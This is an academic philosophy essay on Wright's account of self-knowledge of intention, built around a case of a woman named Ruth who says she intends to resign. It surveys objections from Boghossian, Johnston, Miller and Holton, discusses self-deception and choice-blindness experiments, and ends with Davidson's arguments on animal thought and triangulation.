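Judgement-dependence doesn't fully explain effortless self-knowledge either. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wright's answer to how someone knows a judgement-dependent fact about an object is that she has direct knowledge of her own judgements. This is progress for colours, because it explains knowledge of surfaces by something that looks less puzzling, but it hardly helps with intentions, because Ruth's knowledge of what she is judging is another example of the self-knowledge that needed explaining. If something other than judgement-dependence explains how she knows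 her judgements, perhaps it also explains how she knows her intentions, and then her judgement need not settle what she intends.

### Does it help that Wright isn't trying to reduce anything?

Hossein Khani thinks Boghossian's objection doesn't apply to Wright's account. On his reading, Boghossian assumes that Wright is trying to explain facts about content in more basic terms, and objects that the explanation relies on things that already have content. But Wright disowns that aim, and Hossein Khani calls Wright's account non-reductionist in *Davidson on Pure Intending*. An account that freely uses the notions of intention and judgement can hardly be faulted for presupposing that judgements have content.

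This would be a good answer to a charge of circular definition, but Boghossian probably did not make that charge. A hat is fashionable if and only if the right people judge it *fashionable*, which also uses the concept on both sides, and Boghossian does not object to that. He also does not think that anyone should be reducing content to something else. He admits that his own view, robust realism, leaves him without an explanation of how people know their own thoughts, or of how the content of a thought can help to cause an action. He objects to the claim that judgements determine a whole class of facts when facts about those same judgements belong to the class. That claim faces the same problem whether or not it is offered as a reduction.

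Hossein Khani wants to keep the claim about determination. He writes that a subject's best opinions constitute the facts about what she intends, and that this answers the metaphysical question of what it is to intend something. He can say this about intention, on the terms already described, if he takes the contents of those opinions as given, but he can't say it about content in general.

Wright could also claim less. By 2012 he regretted having called his view "constitutive", because readers took him to mean that a judgement is part of a toothache. He says he meant that a person's view of her own mind constrains what is true of it, that one can know this a priori, and that it doesn't follow from any special skill she has at finding out about herself. Constraint is weaker than determination, and it can run both ways. If two friends have to agree on a restaurant, each one's choice constrains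 the other's, but neither choice settles where they eat. Ruth's judgements and intentions might constrain each other like that, with no need for either to get its content first. Boghossian's objection would then not apply. But it would also be misleading to say that Ruth intends to resign *because* she judges that she does, which is the kind of claim Wright devised his four tests to establish.

A more radical way out, which Wright finds in Wittgenstein and calls the Default View, openly gives up the constitutive claim. On this view, the authority of a person's sincere statements about her own mind is simply a rule of how people talk about minds, and philosophers are wrong to look for an explanation of the rule. No regress can start, because the view doesn't make judgements the source of any facts. The drawback is that it can't explain why Ruth's friends should believe her before they have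 checked.

### Wright turns to an interpreter

Because of the regress, Wright tried a different version of his view. He begins with the idea, which he credits to Davidson, that the truth about a person's mind never goes beyond what an ideal radical interpreter would conclude about her. He then requires the interpreter to respect what the subject says about her own mind as far as possible, in order to secure authority, and to attribute as few states as possible that the subject would not acknowledge, in order to secure transparency. An interpretation that ignored these requirements would not count as making the best sense of the subject, however well it fitted her behaviour.

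Suppose that Ruth announces her intention to resign, drafts a letter and asks a friend about vacancies. On one interpretation, she intends what she says she intends. On another, she wants to frighten her manager into giving her a pay rise, although she would sincerely deny it. If both fit everything she does, the interpreter should favour the first under the instructions. The interpreter works out what Ruth means by "resign", what Ruth believes about the firm and what Ruth intends as parts of one exercise, so she doesn't have to fix the meaning of the announcement first. She may decide that an apparent acknowledgement wasn't one if accepting it would make nonsense of the rest.

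Wright hopes that this stops the regress. Each judgement no longer has to get its content from another, as it did under the old account, because the best interpretation of the whole person assigns all the contents together. He grants that several interpretations may fit equally well and that nobody has spelled out the method in detail, but he says that those difficulties were there from the start.

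Hossein Khani thinks Wright has moved from a first-personal account to an interpreter-based one, and now faces a problem that Wright himself had raised about Davidson's explanation of self-knowledge. He also thinks the move was unnecessary, since he doesn't accept that Boghossian's objection applied in the first place. The move does seem to make self-knowledge harder to explain. If Ruth's intention is whatever the best interpretation of her whole life would attribute to her, her judgement on Sunday is just one piece of evidence for that interpretation, and it isn't clear how she can know what she intends without doing the interpreter's work herself.

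Wright has the beginnings of an answer. Some philosophers think that a person's opinion counts as knowledge if she is reliably right about that kind of subject. Ruth's opinions about herself are bound to be reliable, because the interpreter must agree with her wherever it is reasonable to do so. Ruth doesn't have to keep track of her intentions, and Wright says the purpose of the whole enterprise was to get rid of the idea that she does.

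Wright's earlier account also gave interpreters a role. In *Rails to Infinity* he wrote that a person's claims about her own meanings have authority only if others could interpret her, and her practice can count against what she says. Hossein Khani accepts this as an interpretability constraint. It lets other people overrule Ruth's judgement about what she means without letting them fix what she means. In the 2012 version the interpreter does fix it, but must follow her own judgement wherever possible.

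### Who interprets the interpreter?

Wright doubts, in a footnote, whether he has done more than replace Ruth's attitudes about her own mind with a third party's attitudes. The same doubt applies to any third-personal account. If an interpreter judges that Ruth intends to resign, that judgement can settle the matter only if it has that content, and on a third-personal account it has that content only if an interpreter would judge that it does.

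If a second interpreter fixes the content of the first interpreter's judgements, a third must fix the content of the second's, and so on. If the first interpreter fixes the content of her own judgements, then a first-personal account is true of her, and we would want to know why it isn't true of Ruth. If Ruth and the interpreter interpret each other, each needs the other to have thoughts with content before she can have any. Although the ideal interpreter is imaginary, the account still relies on facts about what she *would* judge, and those are also facts about content.

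A defender of the third-personal account could say that the interpreter's judgements have their contents and offer no further explanation. This repeats the approach of the restricted account of intention, but the restriction is harder to justify here. Wright could at least point to a difference between judging and intending, whereas Ruth's beliefs and the interpreter's beliefs are the same kind of state in two different people.

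On Byrne's version, interpretivism claims only an a priori correlation between what a person means or intends and what an interpreter would judge, so an endless series of interpreters is harmless. A second interpreter would describe the first correctly, a third would describe the second correctly, and none would have to give content to another. The series would be a problem only if each interpreter's judgements got their content from the next interpreter. But Socrates and Euthyphro could both accept a correlation, so Byrne's version is neutral about whether an interpreter's judgement makes anything true.

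Another response is to keep interpretation but drop the judge, as David Lewis did, so that no judgement has to supply the content. More recent work often takes this form. On what Siantonas (2023) calls "rationality-maximizing views", the correct interpretation is roughly the one that makes the subject most rational; Siantonas defends a rival theory based only on belief, not action. Wright's two instructions could belong to such a standard. The best interpretation of Ruth would then be the one that fits her conduct and agrees with her about herself as far as possible, and "what an ideal interpreter would say" would be a vivid way of referring to it. This is probably the safest form of Wright's later proposal. It protects Ruth's special authority and generates no regress, but neither her judgement nor anybody else's ultimately settles what she intends.

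### Johnston's missing explanation

Mark Johnston, who raised the chameleon problem, has a different objection to Wright's method, and it doesn't depend on any regress. People often explain a belief by the fact that the belief is about. John believes that the book is red because it *is* red, and someone may say:

I believe that I intend to go because I do intend to go.

Johnston adds a principle about explanation. If q is true because p is true, and one can know a priori that p and p* are equivalent, then q is also true because p* is true. According to Wright, one can know a priori that a person intends to go if and only if, under good conditions, she judges that she does. Putting the second in place of the first gives:

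I believe that I intend to go because I am attentive, am not deceiving myself, and believe that I intend to go.

This explains nothing, because the belief appears in its own explanation. The first statement seemed true and the second doesn't, so Johnston infers that the two sides are not equivalent a priori. According to Speaks's notes, a concept survives the test only if the original statement wasn't a real explanation. "The smell nauseates her because it is nauseating" explains little, so what counts as nauseating may depend on people's responses. Most of the cases that interest philosophers do involve a real explanation.

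Alexander Miller answered Johnston in a 1995 article, *Objectivity Disfigured*. The natural thing to question is Johnston's principle about explanation. Speaks finds the principle plausible and says that the argument is convincing if one accepts it, but the principle fails for some uses of "because". It is true that it is raining because it is raining. One can also know a priori that it is raining if and only if it is true that it is raining. Johnston's principle would then imply, falsely, that it is true that it is raining because it is true that it is raining. Johnston could reply that he meant causal explanations and that this isn't one.

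The answer then depends on whether Ruth's intention *causes* her to believe that she has it. With colour, a defender of judgement-dependence can accept that there is a cause. The book is red if attentive people in good light would judge it red, and this can explain John's belief much as fragility explains why a glass broke. With intention, only Ruth's judgement counts, and that is the judgement we are trying to explain. Wright put the good conditions at the front of his equation precisely so that being disposed to judge that you intend something would not amount to intending it. So even if Ruth was already disposed on Saturday to judge that she intended to resign, and this explains why she judged it on Sunday, the explanation does not appeal to her intention.

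He would do better to deny that the explanation is causal, and he has independent reasons to, since he doesn't think Ruth detects her intentions at all. "She thinks she intends to resign because she does" would then mean something like "she thinks so, and nothing has led her astray". But people also say things like "She thinks so because she really does intend it, and not because her sister has been working on her." The sister's efforts could certainly cause the belief, and the speaker seems to be offering the intention as a rival cause.

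### Johnston's dilemma

Johnston's other argument goes further than Boghossian's, because it challenges judgement-dependence even about whether a hat is fashionable. He argues that anyone's belief that P could determine what P applies to only if "the belief that P already has some extension associated with it". A belief without such an extension has no content, so it can't settle anything. If Johnston is right, the people who count in matters of fashion can't make a hat fashionable by judging it so unless "fashionable" already applies to some hats and not others.

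He leaves Wright two options. The first is to say that the responses that settle the facts don't involve the concept at all, as when we explain the nauseating by nausea. For intention, this would require something like the equation that replaced "judges that she intends to" with "judges that it is pleasant", which Ruth's trip to the dentist refuted. The second is to give up one-way determination and accept that the judgements and the facts depend on each other.

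Johnston may be asking for more than a judgement needs. When the chair of a meeting declares it closed, her declaration closes it, but her words already had a meaning before she spoke. They had that meaning partly because a great deal follows from a meeting's being closed; for example, nobody can propose a motion, and the secretary stops taking minutes. If nothing followed, it would be unclear what she was declaring. Similarly, "I intend to resign" can have a content before anything settles whether Ruth intends to, because people who intend to resign tend to write letters and look for other jobs, and others may criticise them if they do neither. Ruth's judgement can then settle whether she intends to resign, but only because her conduct, and other people's, has helped to give the judgement its content. This is already a form of interdependence.

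## When the subject and the interpreter disagree: self-deception and error about oneself

If Ruth's conduct helps to give her judgement its content, it can also count against that judgement. So far she has behaved like someone who intends to resign. Suppose instead that she made up her mind on a Sunday in January, but by June her letter is still a draft. Two other firms have invited her to interviews, and she found a reason to decline each time. She has just joined the three-year training scheme. She still sincerely tells her friends that she intends to resign, but they no longer believe her.

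Ruth's friends could be wrong. She may have intended in January to resign and changed her mind in the spring, or she may still intend to resign but lack the nerve. In either case her January judgement was true. But according to a class handout in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Topics in Epistemology* (2015), a decision can fail to produce an intention. A decision is normally a good enough basis for saying that one has an intention, the handout adds, but a record of not following through can outweigh that evidence. Suppose Ruth's decision failed in this way. She told herself that she would resign, but apart from a burst of activity in the first week, she was no more likely to leave than before.

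Philosophers disagree about whether to call this self-deception. On the traditional view, Ruth would have to deceive herself on purpose. According to *A Functional Analysis of Self-Deception*, this leads to a paradox, because she would know what she was planning and so couldn't fall for it. Other theories allow her to deceive herself without intending to. Some treat self-deception as a mere error of self-knowledge, but then people could deceive themselves by accident, which also sounds wrong. Richard Holton argues that self-deception always includes a mistake *about* the self, whether or not the self is also the deceiver. On his view, Ruth counts as self-deceived if she has a motive for her mistake, such as not wanting to think of herself as timid.

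### What each account says about Ruth

On Wright's account, Ruth's judgement stands in January because nobody has evidence against it. By June her friends have plenty of evidence, so they may no longer presume that she isn't deceiving herself, and her judgement no longer settles what she intends. But the provisional equation applies only when its conditions hold, so it doesn't imply that she lacks the intention when they fail. To settle that, Wright requires that what a person says about herself make sense in light of what she does. What Ruth says no longer makes sense in that light, so she doesn't intend to resign.

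It is less clear what he should say about January. People would naturally say that she never really meant to go, and that her later conduct revealed this. On that reading, she was already deceiving herself in January, and her judgement never settled what she intended. If so, it was a fact in January that she did not intend to resign, although she judged that she did. Speaks asks in his notes whether self-deception shows that there are facts about people's intentions that don't depend on what those people think. On this reading it seems to, at least when people are wrong about their intentions.

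Wright's wording also suggests that the evidence changes what counts as the fact. He says that a person's opinions determine her intentions defeasibly, "with defeat conditional on the emergence of evidence". Taken literally, this implies that it was true until Easter that Ruth had intended to resign in January, and that her friends then made it false by comparing notes. It is hard to believe that they could change the past like this.

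Wright can avoid both results if what Ruth intended in January depends partly on what happened afterwards. Similarly, whether a goal in the tenth minute is the winning goal depends on how the match ends. The final whistle doesn't change anything about the tenth minute or reveal a hidden feature of the goal. Wright compares intentions with dispositions because they "have to answer to" an open-ended range of behaviour, which fits this view quite well. The drawback is that Ruth's knowledge in January would also depend on what she did later. Wright could accept this, since he holds only that she was entitled to her claim by default.

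The accounts disagree more sharply when the later conduct never happens. Suppose Ruth's firm had closed in February, before she did anything that conflicted with her judgement. Nothing would have counted against it, so on Wright's account she intended to resign. An interpreter who knew what she would have done if the firm had stayed open would say she didn't. Wright could also allow a judgement to be defeated by what the person would have done. But then Ruth's dispositions would override her judgement even though nobody could have had evidence of them, and it would be hard to maintain that her judgement settled what she intended.

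Davidson's interpreter has no special difficulty with Ruth in January. She looks for the attitudes that make the best sense of everything Ruth does and would do. Here, Ruth probably wants to leave, fears leaving and has a false belief about her own plans. The principle of charity makes the interpreter reluctant to attribute false beliefs, but a motive for the mistake helps to explain it. Writing about irrationality in the 1980s, Davidson suggested that to understand a self-deceived person, one may have to treat parts of her mind as partly separate, each making sense on its own.

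On Dennett's view, Ruth has whatever beliefs and intentions best predict what she will do. Suppose one interpreter says that Ruth mistakenly believes she intends to resign, and another says that she does intend to but is too timid. Both may predict what she says and does equally well. If no further prediction would separate them, Dennett would say there may be no fact about which of them is right. This seems acceptable for some people who dither, but in other cases the person can be made to choose, and what she then does is evidence. For instance, if Ruth's manager offered her a generous payment to leave that afternoon, we could use her answer to tell the two interpretations apart.

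### Miller's objections

In a 1989 article, "An Objection to Wright's Treatment of Intention", Alexander Miller argued that the clause about self-deception violates Wright's independence test. Whether Ruth is deceiving herself about resigning depends on whether she intends to resign. The conditions for a good judgement therefore presuppose the fact that the judgement was supposed to settle. If Holton is right that self-deception always includes a mistake about oneself, this circularity is hard to avoid.

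Wright deletes the clause and relies on a default presumption instead. Miller replied in 2007 that the same problem then arises for the presumption. As Hossein Khani reports the argument, Ruth's judgement counts only if it belongs to a view of herself that is coherent, fits her behaviour and makes sense to other people. Facts about how well she can be interpreted therefore help to determine what she intends, and her judgement doesn't determine those facts. They also better explain why it is reasonable to believe her, so the account fails the extremal condition as well.

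Wright needn't claim that a person's judgement alone fixes what she means or intends. A bill becomes law when a parliament passes it, provided that it doesn't violate the constitution. The constitution limits which votes succeed, but it doesn't pass any laws. Similarly, Ruth's conduct could limit which of her judgements succeed without itself fixing what she means or intends. Hossein Khani also thinks Wright's account may survive the objection that an additional set of facts ruins it.

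The comparison with a constitution works for the intention Ruth claims to have, but less well for those she would deny having. By June she seems to intend to stay, since she is planning her next three years of courses around her shifts. If she does intend to stay, she has an intention that no judgement of hers settled, and her conduct has done more than defeat a claim. Wright accepts that people have such intentions, but his account doesn't explain what makes it true that they do, whereas an interpretivist explains them the same way as any other intention.

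### Holton: detecting an intention

Wright thinks that people know their intentions so well because they don't have to detect them. In *Intention detecting*, Holton (1993) argues that people could still detect their intentions even if Wright is right about the concept of intention. He compares Wright's position with analytic functionalism, a theory on which everyday assumptions define each mental state by what usually causes it and what it usually causes. On such a theory, an intention might be whatever state typically results from a decision, leads to action and makes the person believe she has it. People would then be mostly right about their intentions because a state that rarely produced true beliefs about itself wouldn't be an intention.

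Suppose doctors had first defined measles as whatever illness causes a certain rash. The rash would help to determine which illness counts as measles, but each child would still have the rash because he has the illness, not the other way round. In the same way, people's judgements about their intentions might help to determine which state the word "intention" stands for, even though each person's judgement is an effect of the state she is in. Holton thinks Wright has confused whether we detect our intentions with whether we detect the concept of intention, and that Wright's account shows only that we don't detect the concept.

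This account describes Ruth's case simply. In January she had the belief without the state that normally produces it, just as an allergy can give a child a similar rash. Her friends later discovered something that had been true since January. The account also easily explains the presumption in her favour, because anyone who knows what an intention is knows that people are usually right about their own.

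John Divers and Miller replied to Holton the following year, in "Best opinion, intention-detecting and analytic functionalism" (1994). Jim Edwards had already examined Wright's proposal in the same journal, in "Best Opinion and Intentional States" (1992). A defender of Wright should probably reject Holton's comparison. A functionalist explains the match between intention and judgement by saying that the intention causes the judgement, and Wright's extremal condition is meant to exclude such explanations. Holton's account would then be a rival to Wright's rather than a way of understanding it.

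However, even as a rival, functionalism is a problem for Wright. He argues that his account best explains why we may believe Ruth before checking, but functionalism seems to explain this just as well. It also accounts for Ruth's unacknowledged intention to stay. Wright can reply that a cause inside Ruth doesn't explain why it would be out of place to ask for her evidence. A functionalist will say that she has none to give, because the belief simply arises in her, much as the belief that her leg is bent does. Wright would then have to show that knowing what one intends differs from knowing that one's leg is bent. It isn't enough that an intention has no feel of its own, since a state can cause a belief without feeling like anything.

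Holton had made a related point in 1992, which he summarises in his *Bibliography*. People can be wrong about a topic even if the facts about it depend on their responses. They are infallible only if the response is itself a judgement, it concerns the concept in question, and the people who make it are the ones who use the concept. Nausea isn't a judgement, for example, so someone can wrongly think that a smell is nauseating. Intention on Wright's account seems to meet all three requirements, so he can't drop his conditions when they become awkward, because without them his account wouldn't allow people to be wrong about their own intentions.

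### Is the worry misplaced?

Hossein Khani argues that Wright should never have taken on the problem of self-deception. He distinguishes *wholesale* self-deception, in which a person is wrong about nearly all her attitudes, from *content-specific* self-deception, in which she is wrong about one particular intention. A wholesale self-deceiver wouldn't be rational enough to make judgements about her own mind. Wright's account applies only to rational people who have mastered the relevant concepts, so it already excludes her, as it does parrots and cats.

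Ruth's mistake is content-specific, and Hossein Khani argues that the demand for interpretability can't deal with mistakes of this kind. If it means that Ruth should imagine how an interpreter would see her, the imaginary interpreter will share her mistake. If it means that a real interpreter must confirm each of her intentions, the demand is absurd, because people constantly form intentions that nobody checks. He concludes that Wright can ignore such mistakes as long as they are rare. People also accidentally misstate their intentions, and nobody thinks that Wright must therefore add a condition about choosing the right words.

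This seems too hard on Wright in one way and too easy on him in another. He doesn't need anyone to check Ruth's judgements when she makes them. A will can be valid without a court having examined it, and evidence of forgery can still overturn it. Ruth can also use the evidence against her judgements herself, although Hossein Khani suggests that such evidence helps only other people when he imagines a self-deceived person alone in an abandoned city. She might notice how relieved she felt when each interview fell through. Wright remarks that we are around ourselves more constantly than anyone else is, and that this may explain how we know whether we are patient or conceited. In June Ruth can study herself in the same way, but she then has no special authority about what she finds.

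The comparison with slips of the tongue makes Wright's position look stronger than it is. Someone who makes a slip has judged her intention correctly but chosen the wrong words, whereas Ruth has misjudged her intention. Hossein Khani replies that one can't draw this contrast without assuming facts about what each speaker intends. But anyone who agrees that content-specific self-deception occurs has already assumed that some people misjudge their intentions. Even if such people are rare, Wright can defend only his weaker, default claim, which depends on the presumption that Hossein Khani wants to do without.

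### What the experiments show

How often people are wrong about themselves is partly a question for psychology. In "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed evidence that people often can't say what influenced them. In one of their own studies, they asked 52 shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave a pair's position as a reason, and when asked about it, virtually everyone denied that it had made any difference.

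In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then named examples of various products. Some had learned the pair "ocean–moon", which the experimenters expected to make them think of the detergent Tide. On average, word pairs of this kind doubled the frequency of the expected answers, from 10 to 20 per cent. The students usually gave other reasons for their answers, such as that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mothers used it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their behaviour with common-sense theories about what causes what, and that an observer with the same theories would often give the same explanation.

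Ben Newell and David Shanks criticised the stocking study in a 2014 review of research on unconscious influences. The shoppers may have looked at the pairs from left to right and kept the latest one if it seemed no worse than the one before. In that case position affected their choice only by determining which pair they saw last, and they could have been right to deny choosing a pair for its position. The experimenters should have asked how they had compared the stockings.

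Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) went further in "Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task". They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which woman in each pair was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the participant's reasons. In three of the 15 trials, he used sleight of hand to hand over the other photograph instead. Participants noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time, or about a quarter on a generous count. Many then gave reasons that could only apply to the face they had rejected. One said he liked earrings, though the woman he had picked wasn't wearing any.

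The researchers call this *choice blindness*. They later found it in a supermarket, where 180 shoppers tasted jams and smelled teas and noticed no more than a third of the swaps. But the results depend on how people examine their choices. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment with faces and had a trained interviewer help participants describe how they had made some of their choices. With this help, participants detected 80 per cent of the swaps.

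The shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's study were right about which pair they intended to choose. If they made a mistake, it was about why they chose it. The results therefore don't count against Wright's account, which covers only what people intend. They do count against the view that people also have special authority about the causes of their choices, and they may help explain self-deception. Hubbs (2008), in *The Rational Unity of the Self*, describes the self-deceived person as someone whose own motive leaves him unable to explain such causes. Peter Carruthers argues from findings like these that people always know their own beliefs and intentions by interpreting themselves. This claim goes well beyond what the experiments support, because a person can be a poor judge of causes and still know directly what she has decided.

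The swapped photographs come closer to Wright's subject, because participants were wrong about which woman they had chosen. But Wright's claim is about what someone intends now, whereas the participants had made their choice a few seconds earlier, and the photograph they were holding misled them. When the same researchers later let people choose again between the two faces, those who had accepted a swap tended to prefer the face they had originally rejected. The mistaken belief about their preference had apparently changed it.

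In an experiment before the 2010 Swedish election, Lars Hall and colleagues asked 162 people how they intended to vote, then secretly altered their answers to a questionnaire about policies that divided the two coalitions. Participants noticed no more than 22 per cent of the alterations, and most then defended views that they had just rejected. By the end, nearly half were willing to consider voting for the other side. This suggests that their intentions were easy to change, for instance by changing what they believed about their own opinions. It doesn't show that they had been wrong at the start about how they intended to vote.

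The MIT handout makes a similar point about intention. Believing that she has formed an intention makes a person more likely to think and act as if she has. The judgement then helps to bring about the fact, but this doesn't support Wright, who doesn't hold that Ruth's judgement *causes* her to intend to resign. If it did, there would be a moment, however short, when she had judged but did not yet intend. Something other than her judgement would then determine whether it had produced the intention, and in Ruth's case it evidently hadn't.

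### Expressing an intention or committing oneself

Some philosophers think that Wright misunderstands what Ruth is doing when she says that she intends to resign. Richard Moran objects that we expect a person to speak for her convictions, and "not simply offer" her best opinion about them (quoted in an MIT OpenCourseWare handout). If Ruth told her manager, "In my best judgement, formed attentively, I intend to resign", he might well be unsure whether she was resigning.

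Moran contrasts two questions a person can ask about her own mind. Applied to intention, Ruth can ask what she intends, as if she were studying someone else, or she can ask what to do. Normally she answers the first question by making up her mind about the second. O'Brien notes that Ruth's "authority" could then mean either that she knows best what she intends or that what she intends is up to her. O'Brien finds it unclear how Ruth gets *knowledge* of her intention from the fact that it is up to her, and suspects that Moran may not have been trying to explain this.

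Antonia Peacocke (2018), in *Knowing Yourself is Something You Do*, tries to supply the explanation. People know what they are doing intentionally without having to watch themselves, because they control it. Deciding is also something a person does. Peacocke argues that a single act of thought can be both a decision to resign and a statement to oneself that one intends to resign, so Ruth knows about the intention through making the decision. This works well when the decision produces the intention. In January, however, Ruth controlled what she decided but not whether the decision would leave her with an intention, and she was wrong to think that it had.

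Annalisa Coliva and Akeel Bilgrami can say that Ruth was right all along. They distinguish *commitments*, for which a person is rationally responsible, from *dispositions* to behave in certain ways. A person can have a commitment without living up to it, whereas it is doubtful that anyone has a disposition that never shows itself. On this view, self-deception is a conflict between a commitment and a disposition. Ruth is committed to resigning but disposed to stay, and "I intend to resign" is true because it is about her commitment. In *Précis of Self-Knowledge and Resentment*, Bilgrami (2010) starts from the intuition that self-knowledge is more direct and less prone to error than other knowledge. The distinction lets him keep that intuition for commitments while giving it up for dispositions.

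The disagreement between Ruth and her friends then largely disappears, since they are talking about different things. But her commitment won't much help her manager decide whether to advertise her job. It is also unclear when a commitment ends. If Ruth kept announcing her resignation for thirty years without resigning, it would be strange to say that she intended to resign all that time. If her conduct can end the commitment sooner, other people will have to judge when it has. Hossein Khani similarly objects that Coliva needs some way to detect a conflict between commitments and dispositions and will have to rely on other people's judgements to do it.

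Expressivists explain differently why people don't ask Ruth for evidence. On a simple version that Dichter describes, a first-person statement about one's mind is an outward sign of a mental state, like a cry of pain, and so is neither true nor false. But Ruth can say, "If I intend to resign, I should warn my team", without expressing any such intention, and her friends can say that what she told them in January was false. Dorit Bar-On's version, in *Speaking My Mind* (2004), allows for both. On her view, Ruth's statement that she intends to resign is true if and only if she does intend to, just like an ordinary report, but in making it Ruth expresses the intention itself and not a judgement about it. If she has no such intention, her attempt to express it fails.

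If Bar-On is right, Wright's main reason for thinking that judgement determines intention is much weaker, because Ruth can have authority without her judgement determining anything. But Bar-On's account explains only why we believe Ruth, not what makes her intention an intention to resign rather than to complain. Ruth can express an intention only if it already has a content, so an interpretivist could accept Bar-On's account of authority and keep his own account of content. The view that authority comes from commitment preserves more of Wright's position, since Ruth still settles by her own act what she is committed to. It leaves her dispositions for the interpreter to judge, and the remaining question is whether people who ask what someone intends are asking about commitments or dispositions.

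## What a creature needs before it can mean or intend anything

Ruth can ask herself whether she intends to resign only because she can think about her own mind. Wright builds this ability into his C-conditions, since nobody without the concept of intention can judge that she intends something. Dogs and babies presumably lack that concept. Yet a dog digging under a fence looks very much as if it intends to get out.

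Wright's account leaves open whether the dog has intentions, because the provisional equation applies only when the C-conditions hold, and for a dog they never do. But if the dog does intend to get out, something other than its own judgement makes this true, which raises the question of why the same thing couldn't also determine what people intend. The question is harder to avoid with babies. A one-year-old who crawls across a room for a spoon seems to intend to get it, and a few years later she learns what an intention is. It would be odd if a completely different kind of fact determined her intentions from then on. Wright could answer that intentions like Ruth's, which concern next month and bear on indefinitely many situations, differ in kind from whatever moves the baby, but he would then need to say what the difference is.

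On a third-personal account such as Davidson's, the subject doesn't need the concept of intention. Hossein Khani points out that whoever makes the judgements must have the concepts they involve, and on this account the interpreter makes them. Davidson is nevertheless much stricter than Wright about whether dogs and babies can mean or intend anything.

### The dog under the oak tree

Davidson gave his reasons in "Rational Animals" (1982), reprinted in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (2001). He discusses Norman Malcolm's story of a dog chasing a cat towards an oak. At the last moment the cat swerves and climbs a maple. The dog doesn't see this and barks up into the oak. Malcolm thinks anyone watching could rightly say the dog believes the cat went up the oak.

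Davidson asks what exactly the dog believes. Suppose the oak is also the oldest tree in sight. A person could believe that the cat went up the oak without believing that it went up the oldest tree in sight, because she might not know the tree's age. This difference is hard to make sense of in the dog's case. We could say only that the dog believes *of* that tree that the cat went up it, but Davidson replies that the dog must still think of the tree in some way. To think of it as a tree, the dog needs many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow, need water and burn. Nobody knows how to find out whether a dog believes these things.

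This may show only that English has no sentence for what the dog thinks. Perhaps the dog groups things in its own way, for instance as things that cats run up. Davidson himself says these considerations suggest only that there can't be *much* thought without language.

Davidson also denies that dogs must have beliefs just because it is useful to explain their behaviour that way. Someone who knew nothing about heat-seeking missiles might have no better explanation of a missile's movements than that it wanted to destroy an aeroplane. That person might be justified in saying so, but would be wrong. Davidson knows better because he knows that people who wanted to destroy aeroplanes designed and built the missile. We often have no better explanation of what a dog does, so Davidson needs a further reason to deny that it has beliefs.

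### Surprise and the concept of belief

Davidson imagines that he believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds none. A loud bang could startle him whatever he believed. To be surprised, however, he must notice a contrast between what he believed before and what he believes now. His argument runs as follows:

1. A creature has beliefs only if some things could surprise it.
2. To be surprised, it must come to believe that an earlier belief of its own was false.
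3. So it must have the concept of belief.
4. To have that concept, it must understand that a belief can be true or false whatever the believer thinks, which is to have the concept of objective truth.
5. Only a creature that communicates in language can have the concept of objective truth.
6. So only creatures with language have beliefs.

Intentions go the same way, because Davidson thinks that nothing can intend, want or hope without having beliefs.

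Davidson puts "argument" in quotation marks and admits that he doesn't know how to prove the fifth step, so he offers an analogy instead. A man bolted to the ground could see the direction of an object but couldn't work out its distance. If he could move, he could work it out by taking a second sighting from elsewhere. Davidson suggests that people get the idea of an objective world in a similar way, except that the second sighting comes from another person and language connects the two people.

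Diana Couto (2022) lists ten philosophers who have criticised Davidson's arguments about animals. An obvious objection concerns surprise. Suppose a dog digs where it buried a bone, finds nothing, stops short and starts sniffing around. If this counts as surprise, then surprise doesn't require a belief about a belief, and the second step is false. If it doesn't count, we no longer have a reason to accept the first step, because the dog seems to have had an expectation and given it up. Davidson would say that the dog hasn't grasped the difference between what it believed and what was so. Perhaps it hasn't, but a creature could be right or wrong without knowing about that difference.

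How much the argument demands also depends on what it takes to have the concept of belief. In *Davidson's Master Argument*, Adina Roskies distinguishes a robust concept of belief from a deflationary one and suggests that Davidson needs only the latter. In the standard false-belief test, a child sees a puppet put a toy in a box and leave. Someone then moves the toy, and the child has to say where the puppet will look for it. Most three-year-olds choose the place where the toy really is. If having the concept of belief required passing this test, Davidson's argument would imply that three-year-olds who fail it believe nothing, even though they can talk. He would do better to require only some sense that things may not be as one takes them to be. But weakening the requirement makes it easier to suppose that an ape meets it too.

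Donald Weiss invented a case that threatens the fifth step. Arthur, an intelligent creature from another planet, hatches on earth and grows up alone, without a language. One day he heats a piece of unfamiliar metal and finds that he can't hammer it into shape. He paces, sits motionless for fifteen minutes, then leaps up, builds a much bigger fire and succeeds. Weiss concludes that Arthur has been thinking about his own beliefs. Davidson agrees, provided that Arthur was surprised. But Davidson would need the step that he can't prove in order to deny that Arthur was surprised.

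In "The Emergence of Thought" (1999), Davidson says outright that dogs "do not have beliefs". Couto thinks he meant only that nobody could ever confirm that animals think. That would make his position easier to defend, but it doesn't fit what he says about dogs. He didn't take animals' lack of thought as a reason to treat them worse, though. In a footnote to "Rational Animals", he says he sees no reason to be less kind to creatures without thoughts than to those with them.

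### What a second creature adds

In "The Second Person" (1992), Davidson tries to give a better reason for thinking that language and thought require other people. He considers a child learning to say "table" with a table in front of her. Light travels from the table to her eyes, nerves fire, and she says the word. If someone stimulated the same nerves when no table was there, she would still say "table". The firing of her nerves is therefore a better candidate for the cause of her response than the table is, even though it seems natural to say that she is responding to the table.

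Davidson's solution is to bring in the child's teacher. The teacher finds tables similar to one another, and he also finds the noises the child makes near them similar. If we draw one line from the child towards what causes her response and another from the teacher towards what causes his, the lines meet at the table, and this shared cause is what the child is responding to. Davidson calls this triangulation. He says that without a second creature there is no answer to the question of what the first is responding to, so the second does more than help us find the answer.

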